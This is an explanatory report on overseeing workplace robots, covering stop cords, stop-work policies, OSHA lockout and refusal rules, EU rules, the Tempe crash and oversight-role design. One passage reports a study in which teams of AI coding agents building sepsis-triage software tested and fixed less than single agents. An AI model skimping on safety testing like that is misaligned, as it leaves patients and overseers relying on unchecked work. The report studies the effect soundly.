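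An employer can also keep the role but leave nobody free to do it. Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, "Keep the Line Running" Is Still the Message* (2026) quotes an anonymous 2019 review in which an employee of Hino, a truck maker in the Toyota group, wrote that team leaders were normally covering an absent worker's station. The airport's shift managers were similarly busy when cleaners radioed them about a robot.

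Toyota's managers installed the cord even though they had doubts about giving it to American workers. Kan Higashi, NUMMI's second president, told Adler and colleagues that there had been "heavy arguments" about it, and added, "We wondered if workers would pull it just to get a rest."

NUMMI supported the cord in two ways that most employers of people who work with robots do not. It gave production workers more than 250 hours of training in their first six months, while a typical American car worker usually got 40 hours at most in the first year. Its union contract also committed it to cutting managers' pay and bringing contracted work back in-house before laying anyone off, though many workers doubted this promise at first.

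### When the cord identifies the slow worker

Parker and Slaughter (1989), who wrote about the car industry from a union activist's point of view, thought the right to stop the line was largely an illusion. They accepted that the stop cord worked for everyone while a plant was starting up, because managers wanted to find problems and workers wanted help. But once the line was running at full speed, managers tended to assume that any remaining problem was the worker's fault, and the lights and chimes set off by the cord showed everyone which workers could not keep up.

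NUMMI's rules allowed managers to warn, suspend or dismiss workers who failed to maintain satisfactory production. Parker and Slaughter describe the choices of a worker who fell behind. Pulling the cord drew the group leader's attention, and calling the team leader took help away from others. If the worker let an unfinished job through, the next person was likely to pull the cord. The remaining choice was to follow the car down the line to try to catch up, but that got in the next worker's way.

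At a Mazda plant, a worker pulled the cord several times in one day. The next day, managers watched her and a video camera recorded her work. She then followed the cars further and further down the line until she fell off the end of a raised platform and injured her ankle. Managers told her it was her own fault for not pulling the cord.

This is one story, told by a colleague and written up by campaigners against the system. Adler and colleagues describe the same kind of system more favourably. When a worker pulls the cord, managers learn both that something is wrong and who reported it. The two accounts are compatible if the cord's value depends on how managers use that information. When they use it mainly to judge the worker, people have a good reason not to pull the cord.

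Robots could make this problem worse because they can record far more than a lamp on a board does. Sigma's robots show workers their productivity in real time. According to Kowalski, warehouse robots can also monitor errors and alert workers to those that could lead to counselling for poor performance.

### Why water crews stop so easily

Many employers in hazardous industries have a *stop-work programme*, a formal policy that any worker may halt a job they consider unsafe. Workers often find stopping difficult, however. Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018), in *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, held ten focus groups in the liquefied petroleum gas industry and found that stopping depended on procedures, technical conditions and the people around the worker, as well as the worker's willingness.

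In contrast, Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021) found in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* that workers often stopped jobs. Havinga spent three months at a water utility, rode along with six repair crews, and saw a job stopped on more than half of the days he observed. Operators who worked alone handed over at least part of almost half of their jobs.

The crews didn't think of handing over a job as a safety decision. They did it because another crew had better tools or more people, because the shift was ending, or because a repair would cut off customers' water at dinner time. They told the dispatchers what the job needed and did not have to justify themselves. One operator said the company's safety slogan was just something people say, but that "stopping when you don't feel safe is actually how we do things".

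The company's safety checklists had much less effect. In all but one crew, somebody said that at least one item on that day's lists was impossible to meet. The crews carried on anyway, since the next crew would have had the same problem. Havinga saw only one stop that matched a checklist requirement, when an operator found that a job was inside a rail corridor and asked for a rail observer, a requirement that someone could meet by planning ahead.

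The crews were also less willing to stop when they had no good alternative. They usually continued if a job was urgent and no other crew was free, and they disliked leaving an open hole, which could be dangerous for the public.

Havinga and colleagues define stopping broadly, to include every job that a crew considered leaving unfinished or passing on, so their figures can't be compared with the number of emergency stops at a robot. Their explanation, that stopping is easy when the work will get done some other way, could still apply to robots. A picker whose orders can go to another station loses little by reporting a strange noise, while a picker at the only working station holds up everyone downstream by doing so.

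Havinga and colleagues conclude that policies and training may do little where stopping is already normal. Participants in Weber and colleagues' focus groups found policies useful because workers could cite them as the reason for stopping. Both may be right, since workers who rarely stop need more backing than those who stop every day.

But a stop-work policy can also work against employees. Havinga and colleagues note that stop-work programmes often require workers to sign a pledge to stop unsafe work, which obliges them to stop it and lets the employer hold them accountable after an accident. A de facto safety monitor might then have a duty to stop a robot without having enough time or training to do it well.

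Training people to be more assertive hasn't solved the problem either. Airlines have long taught crew members to challenge their superiors, and some courses made people more willing to do so in exercises. But Havinga and colleagues report that researchers have not found that this kind of crew training as a whole improves safety.

### What stopping costs the worker

The most obvious drawback for a worker who stops a robot is lost time. Suppose a picker has a target of 400 items an hour, the highest figure Reveal reported for Amazon's robotic warehouses, and spends three minutes stopping a robot and explaining why. They then have to pick at a rate of 421 an hour for the other 57 minutes to reach the target. Two such stops in an hour raise the required rate to 444, 11 percent above the target, which a worker already near their limit can't reach safely.

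Idle-time tracking, such as Amazon's "time off task" records, adds the risk of discipline. Unless somebody records the reason, a gap between picks looks the same whether the picker was warning someone about a spill or looking at a phone. This probably makes workers less willing to stop, but neither Kowalski nor Burtch and colleagues measured how often workers stopped a robot.

Evidence on the fear of discipline is mostly indirect. Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* mentions a survey in which many employees feared retaliation if they used a stop-work programme. In an article from SHRM, an association for human resources managers, one safety practitioner, speaking from experience, says that people hold back because they are new to the job or the crew, feel intimidated, or hear from colleagues that "this is how we've always done it".

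In *Why Workers Stay Silent About Safety Risks at Work*, a survey published by the commercial website TRADESAFE, 36 percent of respondents said deadlines had pressured them to bypass safety procedures. In manufacturing, the share was 47 percent. The figures suggest that such pressure is common, but they don't measure how many people failed to stop a dangerous machine.

Temporary workers probably have the most to lose by speaking up. Weber and colleagues' focus groups linked speaking up to job security, according to Havinga and colleagues, and an agency worker whose assignment can end tomorrow has very little job security. Temporary workers are also more likely to be new to the job and the crew. Because Kowalski left them out of his survey, his figures may overstate how much say workers have in Sigma's warehouses.

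An anonymous worker at a Ford plant in Michigan wrote in June 2026 that the company "will do whatever to keep that line running". Graban found similar phrases in about sixty online reviews of Ford plants, mostly from the previous two years. He points out that the sample is too small and self-selected to show how the plants operate.

Graban also argues that many people stop speaking up because nothing happened when they did. That explanation fits the airport better than fear of punishment does. Protecting the cleaners from punishment would not have solved their problem, because they were already complaining openly and had no power to change when or where the robots ran.

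## What does the law let workers stop, and whom does it blame?

American safety law gives workers little power to stop a machine. It places duties on employers and relies on inspectors to enforce them, so a worker who thinks a robot is dangerous usually has to persuade a manager or call the government. European law will require some employers to give real authority to the people who oversee AI systems, but this duty covers few workplace robots and has not yet taken effect for them. After an accident, the consequences for the person who was supposed to be watching the robot depend heavily on whether the victim was a colleague or a stranger.

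### What OSHA uses instead of a robot standard

OSHA has never issued a standard specifically for robots. It refers employers to a chapter on robots in its technical manual, dated September 2021, but the manual is only guidance, so inspectors have to rely on older, more general rules.

The *general duty clause* of the 1970 Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. To use it, OSHA has to show that the employer or its industry recognised the hazard and that a workable remedy existed. An employer can hardly claim that a hazard described in a voluntary robot standard was unknown. Lipscombe, in *Do more robots really lead to fewer workplace accidents?*, cites a robot trade association's view that OSHA will have no issues with employers who meet the main American standard, though this is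 not a legal guarantee.

Machine guarding rules require guards that keep operators and other employees away from moving parts. The rules suit a caged robot arm but are harder to apply to a mobile robot, whose danger zone moves with it.

The *lockout/tagout* rule matters most for handling exceptions. OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* lists "unjamming" among the servicing tasks it covers when the machine could start unexpectedly or release stored energy. Before anyone clears such a jam, a trained employee has to shut the machine down, isolate it from its energy source, attach a lock, release any stored energy and check that the machine is de-energized. Pressing a stop button is not enough, because push buttons and selector switches are not isolating devices under the rule.

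### May a worker clear a jam on a live machine?

Full lockout takes time. If it took five minutes and a robot jammed ten times a shift, the robot would lose 50 minutes a day. The rule therefore has an exception for minor servicing during production. OSHA's *Lockout/Tagout*, an online guide, explains the criteria, which lead to the following questions for a jam:

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
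| Could the machine start unexpectedly or release energy and hurt the worker? | Go on | The lockout rule does not apply |
| Is the machine in normal production? | Go on | Lock it out |
| Must the worker bypass a guard, or put a body part where the machine works or moves? | Go on | Lockout is not required, but guarding rules apply |
| Is the task routine, repetitive and integral to production? | Go on | Lock it out |
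| Does some other measure protect the worker effectively? | The worker may clear the jam without lockout | Lock it out |

The employer has to prove that a task qualifies for the exception to lockout, according to ISHN's *LOTO standard exemptions can save time if followed correctly*. J. J. Keller, a compliance publisher, quotes OSHA as limiting the exception to cases where lockout would prevent the machine from "economically being used in production". A jam does not qualify just because it happens while the line is running, as OSHA (2002) explained in a letter.

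Several of the answers are debatable for a robot. OSHA describes normal production as the time when a machine is performing its intended function, and a stalled robot arguably isn't doing that. "Routine" means the task follows established practice, and "integral" means production depends on it. Plastic strips stopped the driverless forklifts in Washington State often enough that clearing the plastic was repetitive, but removing loose wrapping is less obviously essential to moving pallets.

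The last question would probably have decided that case under the federal test. OSHA accepts a control switch as alternative protection if only the person doing the work controls it. A forklift's emergency stop might therefore satisfy the exception, though it could never count as lockout. If the dock coordinator reached under the forks without pressing it, he had neither lockout nor alternative protection.

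The recycling sorters' homemade tools are a better fit for the exception, which allows specially designed tools. If a sorter can free the rubbish without reaching past a guard or into a danger zone, the job doesn't need the exception. If she has to reach in, the plant would need to show that the tool protects her, which is difficult if nobody has assessed it.

The more often a robot jams, the easier it is to argue that clearing the jam is routine and repetitive, as the exception requires. An employer still has to provide effective protection, but whether a better design would have prevented the jam is not part of the test.

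The training requirements also fit de facto safety monitors poorly. Employees who lock out machines must learn to recognise and control hazardous energy, while those who only work nearby need instruction in the purpose and use of the procedure. A worker moves into the first group when their "duties include" servicing, so an employer can overlook someone who clears jams informally because it never listed the task among that person's duties. That omission is no legal excuse, since the employer must ensure that the machine is isolated before "any employee" services it.

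OSHA may relax its rule on stop buttons and similar controls. In *The Control of Hazardous Energy (Lockout/Tagout)* (2019), the agency asked for evidence on when control circuits could safely replace physical isolation, and on the hazards and benefits of robots. Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda* (2026) reported that OSHA planned to publish a proposed rule by November 2026, probably allowing computer-based controls. The proposal does not seem to have appeared by early December. Such a rule could help technicians who need the power on to find a fault, but it would also make their safety depend on software instead of a padlock, which a colleague at another panel can't override.

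### When may a worker refuse?

A dispute about clearing fallen parts established the federal right to refuse dangerous work. In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court described an appliance factory in Marion, Ohio, where overhead conveyors carried components and a wire-mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor caught those that fell. Maintenance workers spent several hours a week removing objects from the screen. In June 1974, one of them fell through it and died.

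Twelve days later, a foreman ordered Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell to work on a section of the old screen, apparently against the company's new instructions. They had already complained to two managers, and Deemer had called OSHA. They refused the order, lost six hours' pay and received written reprimands. The Labor Department sued on their behalf. Five and a half years after the refusal, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the regulation that protected them.

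In *Clarification of the Work Refusal Standard under 29 CFR 1977.12(b)(2)*, Garrahan (2016), then head of OSHA's whistleblower directorate, lists its five requirements:

- The worker reasonably fears death or serious injury.
- The worker refuses in good faith.
- There is no reasonable alternative to refusing.
- There is too little time to have the danger removed through the usual legal channels.
- Where possible, the worker has asked the employer to correct the danger, without success.

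Suppose a supervisor tells a sorter to reach into a robot's cage while the arm is moving. The sorter asks to lock the robot out first, and the supervisor says there is no time. If she refuses to reach in, the law would probably protect her. If the supervisor agrees to the lockout or offers her another task, she has a reasonable alternative and would lose that protection if she still refuses to work.

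A vaguer worry is much harder to defend. Garrahan describes an operator of a large machine with many blind spots who asked for someone to help him avoid hitting people. His employer pointed out that no other operator had a helper, and OSHA dismissed his complaint because he did not have a reasonable fear of death or serious injury. A worker who thinks a robot has been moving strangely would face the same difficulty, although noticing odd behaviour early is one of the most useful things a monitor can do.

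OSHA's staff have sometimes applied the requirements too strictly. Garrahan describes a labourer whose employer fired him about ten minutes after he refused to drive a forklift he said he had never been trained to use. Investigators dismissed his complaint because he had not called OSHA, without checking whether he had had time to. In fiscal 2014, about 22 percent of the cases discussed in OSHA's internal reviews involved a possible misapplication of the refusal rule.

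Workers may also think the requirements for refusing dangerous work are stricter than they are. OSHA's public explanation, *Workers' Right to Refuse Dangerous Work*, says a worker must genuinely believe in an "imminent danger", while Garrahan's guide for investigators says the risk need not be imminent. Workers have only 30 days to report retaliation, and under the federal act only the Labor Department can take the employer to court.

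Even a protected refusal does not give a worker stop authority. The Supreme Court noted that the regulation does not require employers to pay workers who refuse, or let workers order the employer to fix the hazard. The regulation protects people who decline to expose *themselves* to danger, and does not clearly cover a picker who halts a robot to protect a colleague. But Garrahan treats raising a safety concern with management as a protected activity in its own right, so the picker may have more protection for warning management than for stopping the robot.

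Workers who stop together can use labour law instead. In a settlement with the Teamsters union, Amazon withdrew attendance penalties for people who had joined a lawful strike or walkout, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon to Restore Time Off Deductions for Striking Workers* (2026). Union contracts can grant broader rights to refuse work, though OSHA cannot enforce those rights.

### Quota laws and the Amazon settlement

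California passed the first state law on warehouse quotas, which took effect in 2022, and New York, Washington, Minnesota and Oregon followed. These laws generally require large warehouse employers to disclose quotas in writing and forbid quotas that prevent workers from taking breaks or following safety rules.

California's law also counts time spent complying with safety rules as productive time. In the earlier example, three minutes spent stopping a robot raised a picker's required rate from 400 items an hour to 421. If that time counts as productive, the rate stays at 400. The protection is less clear for a picker who warns a colleague about a spill, unless a safety rule required the warning.

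These laws have been hard to enforce. California fined Amazon $5.9 million in 2024 for failing to give workers written notice of their quotas, and Amazon replied that it had no fixed quotas. In New York, workers say Amazon has sidestepped the state's 2022 quota law and ignored a 2024 law on reducing injuries. Open Society Foundations' *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable* reports that the state's labour department began investigating the Staten Island warehouse in early November 2026. The foundations support the union's campaign, and the state has not yet published any findings.

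OSHA's case against Amazon concerned strain injuries. *US Department of Labor announces settlement with Amazon requiring corporate-wide ergonomic measures* (December 2024) describes a settlement that covers ten inspected sites and requires the company to assess ergonomic risks across its warehouses, update the assessments every year and let workers raise concerns anonymously. Amazon paid $145,000, which is more than 90 percent of the penalties OSHA had sought and less than a dollar for each of the several hundred thousand workers the agreement covers.

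Amazon stresses that OSHA withdrew nine of the ten citations and did not order new safety controls. The department's summary of the terms doesn't mention quotas or a right to stop work. The agreement was to last two years, so it expires this month unless one side has already ended it.

A smaller employer has accepted a much more specific commitment. Fuyao, a maker of car glass, settled with the Labor Department after a worker at its Ohio plant lost a finger while replacing part of a furnace. Occupational Health & Safety's *Fuyao Agrees to Safety Overhaul After Worker Amputation* (2026) reports that the company will pay $399,999 and employ 12 full-time safety professionals and a safety manager. Safety staff must cover every shift and have the authority to halt work. The settlement gives that authority to specialists, so a furnace worker on the same shift still has to find one of them or rely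 on the right to refuse.

### How much enforcement is there?

OSHA had 736 inspectors in June 2025, 110 fewer than in February of the year before, according to Bloomberg Law's *Worker Safety Agency Lost Scores of Inspectors Under Trump 2.0* (2026). The agency's head, David Keeling, has said he wants to fill 180 vacancies. Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Workplace Safety Chief Calls New Inspectors Top Priority* (2026) attributes the decline partly to a hiring freeze that began under the Biden administration.

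Inspections also fell. *Apparent Downward Trend in OSHA Enforcement* (Deffebach, Kapoor and Keller, 2026) cites internal figures, published by Democratic senators, that show 23,531 inspections from April to September 2025, down from 29,229 a year earlier. Citations for willful violations, the most serious category, fell by 42 percent. FastDOL (2026), a data newsletter, found a smaller fall of 13.5 percent in federal inspections and a 5.3 percent rise in states that run their own agencies.

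Warehouses remain a formal priority for OSHA, which renewed its warehouse inspection programme for five years in August 2026 (Occupational Health & Safety, *OSHA Renews Warehouse Safety Emphasis Program and Expands Inspection Guidance*, 2026). Its listed targets include forklifts, ergonomic risks and heat, but not robots as such. OSHA also skipped its usual inflation increase in fines for 2026 (Occupational Health & Safety, *Hawaii OSHA Keeps Penalty Levels Unchanged for 2026*, 2026). A worker who calls OSHA about a robot therefore depends on an agency with fewer staff and slightly lower penalties, in real terms, than a year earlier.

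### What will European law require?

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, applies from 20 January 2027 and mainly binds manufacturers. Where relevant, it calls for mobile machines that drive themselves to have a supervisory function, which lets a person remotely receive information from the machine and stop it, restart it or send it to a safe position. The function must also alert the supervisor to dangerous situations that need intervention. The airport's shift managers had no such function and learned of a stalled robot by radio from a cleaner.

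The AI Act has stronger requirements for human oversight. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, override it, and halt it with a stop button or similar procedure. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to support them. Employers must also inform workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

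But most workplace robots are not high-risk AI systems under the Act. An AI component in a machine generally counts as high-risk only if it performs a safety function and the machine needs an outside conformity assessment. The Machinery Regulation requires that assessment for safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, but it is debatable whether that phrase covers a network that stops learning once installed.

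| Machine or software | Likely to be high-risk under the Act as first adopted? |
|---|---|
| Recycling arm that uses AI to pick plastics inside a fence | No, because the fence provides the protection |
| Warehouse robot that stops with conventional scanners | No |
| Soldering robot whose neural network detects people, if sold in the EU | Probably, because the network performs a safety function |
| Software that times pickers and evaluates their performance | Probably, under a separate list for managing workers |

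The software that times a picker may therefore require a competent human overseer while the robot that brings the shelves does not.

The Act's rules were originally due to apply in August 2026 to high-risk systems such as worker-management software, and in August 2027 to AI built into regulated products. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. They also agreed to remove machinery from the Act's direct scope and let the Commission add AI requirements to the machinery rules instead. Since those rules mainly bind manufacturers, the employer's duty to give overseers authority may not carry over to robots.

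An older European law, a 1989 directive, may help workers more. It protects people who leave their workstation because of serious, imminent and unavoidable danger. It also requires employers to ensure that workers who cannot reach a supervisor can act themselves to avert such danger, and it protects those workers from being penalised unless they were careless or negligent. This second provision covers danger to other people, so it comes closer to stop authority than the American right to refuse.

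### The moral crumple zone

Legal duties on employers don't settle who takes the blame when a machine hurts somebody. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for cases in which the nearest human takes the blame for a system that person barely controlled. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, blaming the human protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

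Elish developed the idea from accidents such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. In both, public accounts emphasised the operators' errors, although confusing displays or automation had shaped what the operators knew and could do. Her argument is about how much of the responsibility the operators end up carrying, and it can hold even if they made real mistakes.

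### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents, found that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip and that she had looked away from the road for about a third of the time. Police said she was streaming a television show, while her lawyers said she was only listening to it.

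The NTSB also found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in to avoid hard braking after false alarms. The car sounded a warning 0.2 seconds before the impact.

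Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. The design therefore relied on the safety driver in an emergency but gave her no useful warning. Months earlier, the company had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. It had a camera pointed at the driver but rarely checked the recordings.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak driver supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's crossing. In 2019, a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

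There is a good case for holding Uber's safety driver responsible. Uber had hired and trained her to watch the road and prohibited phone use. Her steering wheel and brake pedal worked, so she had far more control than the people in Elish's examples. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Ordinary lapses of attention during a dull task are hard to prevent, but looking at a phone for a third of a trip goes well beyond that.

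The idea of a moral crumple zone explains who was punished better than it explains who was found at fault. Uber's managers knew or should have known that people become complacent beside automation, and they removed several protections against it, but only Vasquez was convicted. Her guilt does not explain why no one else faced criminal consequences for the decisions that made her the last safeguard.

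### Safety drivers on their own responsibility

For *Work with AI and Work for AI* (2023), Chu, Zong and colleagues interviewed 26 current and former safety drivers from eight self-driving car companies in China. Chinese traffic law did not recognise the car as a responsible party, so a driver could lose licence points for a violation the software caused. One driver said the company paid them compensation, but nobody could give back the points. Many of the drivers had previously driven taxis or trucks, and a damaged record could keep them from getting their next job.

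Two-thirds said their company's rules for allocating responsibility were unfair. Some firms had zero tolerance for accidents, and at least one held an experienced driver responsible for the accidents of a new driver they had trained. Others reduced the driver's responsibility if the car was in autopilot mode. One driver explained that even this was little help, because drivers who take over just before a crash may be held responsible for being involved, while those who don't take over have failed to do their job.

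The interviews also offer some support for holding monitors accountable. Of the 26 drivers, 24 said that supervising the car took much more attention than driving it, and they linked this partly to their own safety and job performance. But they usually drove for no more than an hour at a time, in busy city traffic, so their conditions were much better for staying attentive than those of someone watching a robot all shift. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that drivers may have been reluctant to admit lapses.

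A strict rule can also encourage unnecessary interventions. Most of the drivers (21) preferred to take control in a risky situation even if the car might be making the right decision. That may be sensible in a car that is still being tested, but a warehouse that blames monitors for every missed fault and penalises false stops leaves them no safe choice.

Responsibility can also disappear instead of falling on the nearest human. Robotaxi companies employ remote assistants who advise a car when it gets stuck, and tend to insist that these people have no safety role because the car makes the final decision. In *Remote Operators and Their Accountability*, Yoshida summarises the safety engineer Phil Koopman's objection that advice which changes a car's movements clearly affects safety. If a company denies this, an injured person may have to prove that the software was defective, which is more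 expensive and harder to win than a negligence claim. Koopman suggests that companies deny the safety role because admitting it would invite regulation, but this is speculation.

### Why factory cases usually end differently

In the United States, a worker injured by a robot normally claims workers' compensation, which pays regardless of fault. In exchange, the worker generally can't sue the employer but, as Lipscombe notes, can still sue the robot's manufacturer. A compensation board normally doesn't have to decide whether the dock coordinator in Washington should have pressed the emergency stop.

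OSHA also issues its citations to employers. The 1970 act tells employees to follow safety rules but sets no penalty for those who don't. After the Michigan foreman's death, state inspectors cited the company, even though he had not locked out the robot. This is nearly the opposite of a moral crumple zone, because the inspectors held the organisation responsible rather than the last person to make a mistake.

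Workers can still be blamed in other ways. An employer can contest an OSHA citation by arguing that an employee's misconduct was unpreventable. To succeed, it has to show that it had a rule, taught it, checked for violations and disciplined people who broke it. This defence gives companies a reason to train workers properly, but also to discipline them for skipping lockouts that production targets left little time for. Occupational Health & Safety's *Why Lockout/Tagout Violations Persist Despite Clear OSHA Standards* (2026) argues that people often blame lockout failures on individual mistakes when production pressure and complex systems contribute. A robot maker that is sued can also argue that the worker misused the machine.

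The difference between Tempe and the factory cases therefore depends more on who was hurt than on the robots. Compensation law covers employees hurt at work, including the 24 people exposed to bear repellent in New Jersey, but not a passenger who slips on water from a cleaning robot. That passenger can sue the contractor or the airport, and the contractor would then have a reason to ask which cleaner should have seen the spill. The cleaner could lose the job but would be unlikely to pay damages personally, because employers are usually liable for their employees' negligence. Criminal charges would be very unlikely for a wet floor, but they are more conceivable when a worker is assigned to monitor a heavy machine that moves among the public, as Vasquez was.

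## How should a human oversight role be designed?

Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in the Tempe crash, had a job title, training and a working brake pedal, but she was alone on a dull task and got almost no warning. The airport's cleaners noticed plenty of faults but had no training and no say over the robots.

The evidence on workplace robots supports seven conditions for an effective oversight role. No study has tested all seven together, and some are much better supported than others.

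| Condition | Evidence | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| A named person holds the role | Airport cleaners asked for one, and stalled robots waited for whichever manager was free | Everyone nearby can assume that somebody else is dealing with the robot |
| The role has its own hours | Cleaners had to leave their routes, and pickers' timers keep running | The worker rushes the jam or ignores it |
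| Information arrives in time, including notice of software changes | Shift managers linked four stray-robot incidents to unannounced updates | Staff can't tell when to be more careful |
| The holder practises the skills | Bainbridge's operators lost skills they no longer used, and a "jam breaker" could not restart a belt | The person who has to take over is a novice |
| The holder can stop the robot without penalty | Workers pulled Toyota's cord constantly where help came, and avoided a similar cord where managers watched them | Doubtful cases go unreported |
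| Reports reach people who can fix the machine, and get an answer | A shift manager left a scrubber on a broken robot to find out whether anyone had looked at it | The fault returns and people stop reporting it |
| Engineers have removed the hazards they can | A forklift that restarted by itself killed a worker clearing plastic | One lapse of attention can be fatal |

An employer should start with the last condition, for example by fitting a restart interlock to a forklift, because meeting it means less depends on the other six.

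Giving notice of software changes has the weakest evidence, since it rests on two managers' memories, but it takes almost no effort. A supplier could send a two-line message with the date of each update and any likely change to the robots' routes, and the person in the oversight role could then follow each robot on its first run after the update.

### Why name one person?

When everyone shares a duty, it can easily happen that no one takes responsibility for it. In the aviation studies mentioned earlier, pairs caught no more autopilot failures than one person did, which suggests this problem.

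Something similar happens in teams of AI agents, although this is not evidence about people. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had one manager agent and eight coding agents build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The teams' software generally missed more cases than a single agent's, largely because agents in teams tested the whole system less often and fixed fewer of the problems they found.

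Telling all eight AI coders that each was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help. Making one of them the safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by about 26 percentage points compared with the ordinary team. Combining the lead with a written safety specification raised it by 32 points. The effect of the lead alone varied across the five models, all from Anthropic.

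Naming someone is not enough, though. *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff et al., 2025) analysed interviews with 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance software. It examined whether the software behaved as drivers expected, and whether somebody understood it and accepted responsibility for what it did. Tesla makes the driver responsible, and its notice to early users warned that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". Drivers still followed the safety rules inconsistently. The notice is honest, but drivers must be ready at every moment for a failure that the software does not signal.

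### Two hours that nobody counts

Suppose an airport runs four cleaning robots, each of which stops six times in an eight-hour shift, and each stop takes a worker five minutes. The robots then need this much help per shift:

4 robots × 6 stops × 5 minutes = 120 minutes

If ten cleaners share the stops equally, each spends 12 minutes a shift on them, or 2.5 percent of their time. A manager would probably not shorten a route for that, and the payroll would not show that the robots need any labour. But over 250 shifts, the ten cleaners together spend 500 hours on the robots, a quarter of a full-time job. The numbers are invented, but 12 minutes is close to the ten that a staff member at the real airport complained about.

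Making robot care a named duty makes the two hours it takes visible. The airport's cleaners made four rounds in an eight-hour shift, so two hours is one round. Whoever looks after the robots should have three rounds instead of four, and the employer has to find somebody for the fourth or accept that no one will do it. The employer can also see whether the robots are worthwhile, because robots that save less than two hours of cleaning per shift take more labour than they replace. The oversight duties in the EU's AI Act don't specify hours.

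Five minutes per stop may also be too low. If the cleaner has to walk two minutes each way, the total rises to 216 minutes, or 45 percent of a job.

Uncounted work of this kind can add up in other occupations too. Kang and Fox cite research on people who do small paid tasks online. When researchers counted the unpaid time they spent finding tasks, writing to clients and managing payments, their hourly earnings were nearly 25 percent lower on average than earlier reports had suggested.

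Counting robot stops may lead to more surveillance of workers. Riek and Irani repeat the anthropologist Lucy Suchman's warning that making hidden work visible can have this effect. An employer could reduce the risk by recording the robot and location of each stop, but not which worker responded.

### One person, a rota or remote support?

The employer could give the two hours to one person, rotate them among the ten cleaners, or pass some of the work to a remote operator.

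A dedicated person who does nothing else would work for two hours and wait for six, and long uneventful waits are bad for attention. Adding more robots fills the time but makes stalled robots wait longer. If stops come at random and each takes five minutes, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait before the person is free:

wait = share of time busy × 5 minutes / (2 × (1 − share of time busy))

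With four robots, the person is busy a quarter of the time, and a stalled robot waits about 50 seconds. The wait rises to two and a half minutes with eight robots and seven and a half minutes with twelve. These times don't include walking. An employer that wants somebody to reach a puddle quickly has to pay for some idle time or give the person other work that they can easily leave.

The dedicated person also needs a deputy who knows the same codes. The Michigan foreman's colleagues were stuck because only one person on the shift knew the code they needed.

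A rota spreads the knowledge among the ten cleaners. Each would look after the robots on 25 shifts a year and deal with about 600 stops, which is plenty of practice for ordinary jams but not for rare faults. If one stop in 1,000 is unusual, the airport has six such faults a year. A dedicated person would see most of them, while each cleaner on the rota would see one every 20 months on average, so the rota would need drills.

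Training ten people for two days each also takes 160 hours, compared with 32 for one person and a deputy. But with rotation, managers wouldn't have to choose between the most senior cleaner and the most capable one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also recommends rotation for people who work with AI agents, to prevent fatigue and uncritical reliance on the software.

Remote support lets one operator serve several sites and gain experience with unusual problems. The airport's technician already gave this kind of support for some faults. If a remote operator could clear a third of the stops, the work on site would fall from 120 minutes to 80. Someone on site would still have to dry the floor or fetch the fallen bottle.

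A remote operator also creates a new hazard, because they could restart a machine while somebody is reaching into it. To prevent this, the person beside the robot needs a lock that nobody else can release.

| | One person and a deputy | Rota of ten | Remote support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on site per shift | 2 hours, plus any idle time | 2 hours | 80 minutes, if a third of stops need no one on site |
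| Initial training | 32 hours | 160 hours | Remote operators, plus safety training on site |
| Practice with rare faults | About six a year | One every 20 months per person | Good, if the operator serves many sites |
| Main weakness | Depends on one person being free | Skills fade between turns | A restart can endanger somebody nearby |

For an airport of this size, a rota of three or four cleaners who want the job is probably the best compromise. With four people, each would see one or two unusual faults a year, and training would take 64 hours.

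Relying on a supplier for remote help also has a longer-term drawback. In *Key Considerations for the Automation of Physical Work in Organizations*, Gomez-Beldarrain, Verma and colleagues cite earlier research in which workers became increasingly dependent on suppliers' services after automation. For their own study, they examined five automation projects at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, including baggage robots and a driverless bus, and interviewed 16 of the people planning them. The planners tended to see automation as a strong solution to problems such as staff shortages, and often treated people's roles as an afterthought.

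The driverless bus affects airline crews, bus coordinators and traffic authorities as well as drivers, so a planner who consults only the person beside the machine will miss some of the work involved.

Workers can sometimes gain a say over new technology through their contract. Kang and Fox describe American hotel workers who, after a two-month strike, won a clause that lets them bargain when their employer introduces new technology. The airport's cleaners also worked in a unionised workplace, but the administrators still decided when the robots ran.

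### Can people oversee AI decisions?

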